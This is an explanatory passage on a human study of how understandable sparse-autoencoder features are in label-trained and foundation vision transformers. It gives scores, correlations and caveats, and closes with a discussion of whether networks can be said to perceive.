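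Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from class labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they then selected the three features that contributed most to the network's output, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

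Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates the feature, nine photographs that also strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature is active. In the "where" task, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the "what" task, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. About 440 people took part, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave roughly 13,400 responses.

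The score for a click, called localizability, depends on its rank $p$, the share of the image with lower activity than the chosen spot. If $p_\mu$ is the rank of the image's average activity, then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a feature is active in only one small spot, its average activation might fall at rank 0.8, because most of the image is below that average. A click at rank 0.95 then scores 0.875, and one at rank 0.6 scores 0.375.

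Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility measures how well a description matches the relevant parts of the nine photographs, according to a separate copy of CLIP. Chance-level plausibility is 0.19. Agreement measures how similarly different people describe the same feature. The table gives medians, with localizability multiplied by 100, except for confidence, which is an average on a scale from 1 to 5.

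| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where: localizability | 80.3 | **86.0** | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| What: plausibility | **0.274** | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| What: agreement | 0.493 | **0.519** | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | **3.68** | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, trained on labels, scored higher than all four foundation models of the same "base" size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although the model scored lowest on localizability and agreement. Feeling that a feature makes sense is therefore poor evidence of understanding it, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people only for their impressions.

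The size of ViT-B's lead on the "where" task depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks using heatmaps made with a different method, ViT-B was still first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S, which had been slightly ahead of DINOv3 and CLIP, fell behind both. ViT-B's lead on plausibility is more secure, because it also beat the foundation models when six other vision-language models scored the descriptions.

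The choice of images and features may also have favoured label-trained networks. All the photographs came from ImageNet, and the researchers selected the features that mattered most for naming ImageNet classes. Networks trained on class labels are likely to have features that correspond to nameable categories. The foundation models could have understandable features for depth or layout that this selection left out.

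### What makes a feature easier to understand

More accurate networks were not easier to understand. The correlations between ImageNet accuracy and the three measures were −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48, none of them statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between performance and interpretability. But with six networks, only a correlation of about 0.8 or stronger would be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate trade-off. The three measures also correlated negatively with performance at dividing a scene into labelled regions, but their correlations with performance at grouping the parts of one object were close to zero.

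Interpretability correlated much more strongly with how concentrated a feature's activity is within the image. The researchers scored each heatmap from 0, for equal activity everywhere, to 1, for activity at a single pixel. A network's average score correlated with localizability at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82. Focused features are probably easier to understand because people have to guess what matters in a heatmap that covers a whole street.

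The scoring formula doesn't explain this advantage. A random click scores $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.5 only if the average activity has the middle rank. For the small spot in the example, random clicks average 0.35, so the formula slightly disadvantages focused features.

DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on the "where" task. But the two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that encouraging local features caused the higher score.

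Networks that grouped images into broad categories as people do also had more understandable features. On one collection of human similarity judgements, this agreement correlated with the three measures of interpretability at 0.84 to 0.85. On the data from Muttenthaler and colleagues, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability. Neither did using the same image regions as people, which Linsley and colleagues had trained networks to do.

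Six networks are too few to separate these explanations, because focused activity and human-like categories may occur together for some other reason. Five of the six were also the same size, so the gap between models trained on labels and foundation models could change in larger networks. Training networks that differ only in whether the training objective favours local features would directly test the most promising explanation.

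### What "perceive" can mean here

If perceiving a pattern only means responding to it, networks perceive many that people don't, including the faint ones that Ilyas and colleagues isolated. Fewer patterns count if the network must also rely on them to decide, because it can contain information that has no effect on its answers.

Fabian Offert and Peter Bell, who study machine vision from a humanities perspective, use the term "perceptual bias" for the difference between how people expect a system to represent the visual world and how it actually does. They distinguish this from bias in the training images, because the system's design also affects what it can represent. When people call a direction in a network "whiskers", they tend to assume that it covers everything they mean by whiskers and nothing else, which may be wrong.

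A common objection to the word "perceive" is that sensitivity to patterns is not perception. A smoke alarm is sensitive to smoke, but few people would say it perceives a fire. On a stricter view, perceiving an object requires keeping track of it as one thing while its appearance changes with distance, angle and light.

Image classifiers partly meet this requirement, since they can give a cat the same label in many positions. But their metamers show that they also treat some noise as equivalent to the cat, so the network's constant response doesn't correspond exactly to the object a person sees. This mismatch doesn't settle whether classifiers meet the requirement, because an animal with different eyes would also confuse things that people can tell apart. Metamers, brain predictions and clicking tasks measure only activity and behaviour, so they can't show whether a network has any visual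 experience.
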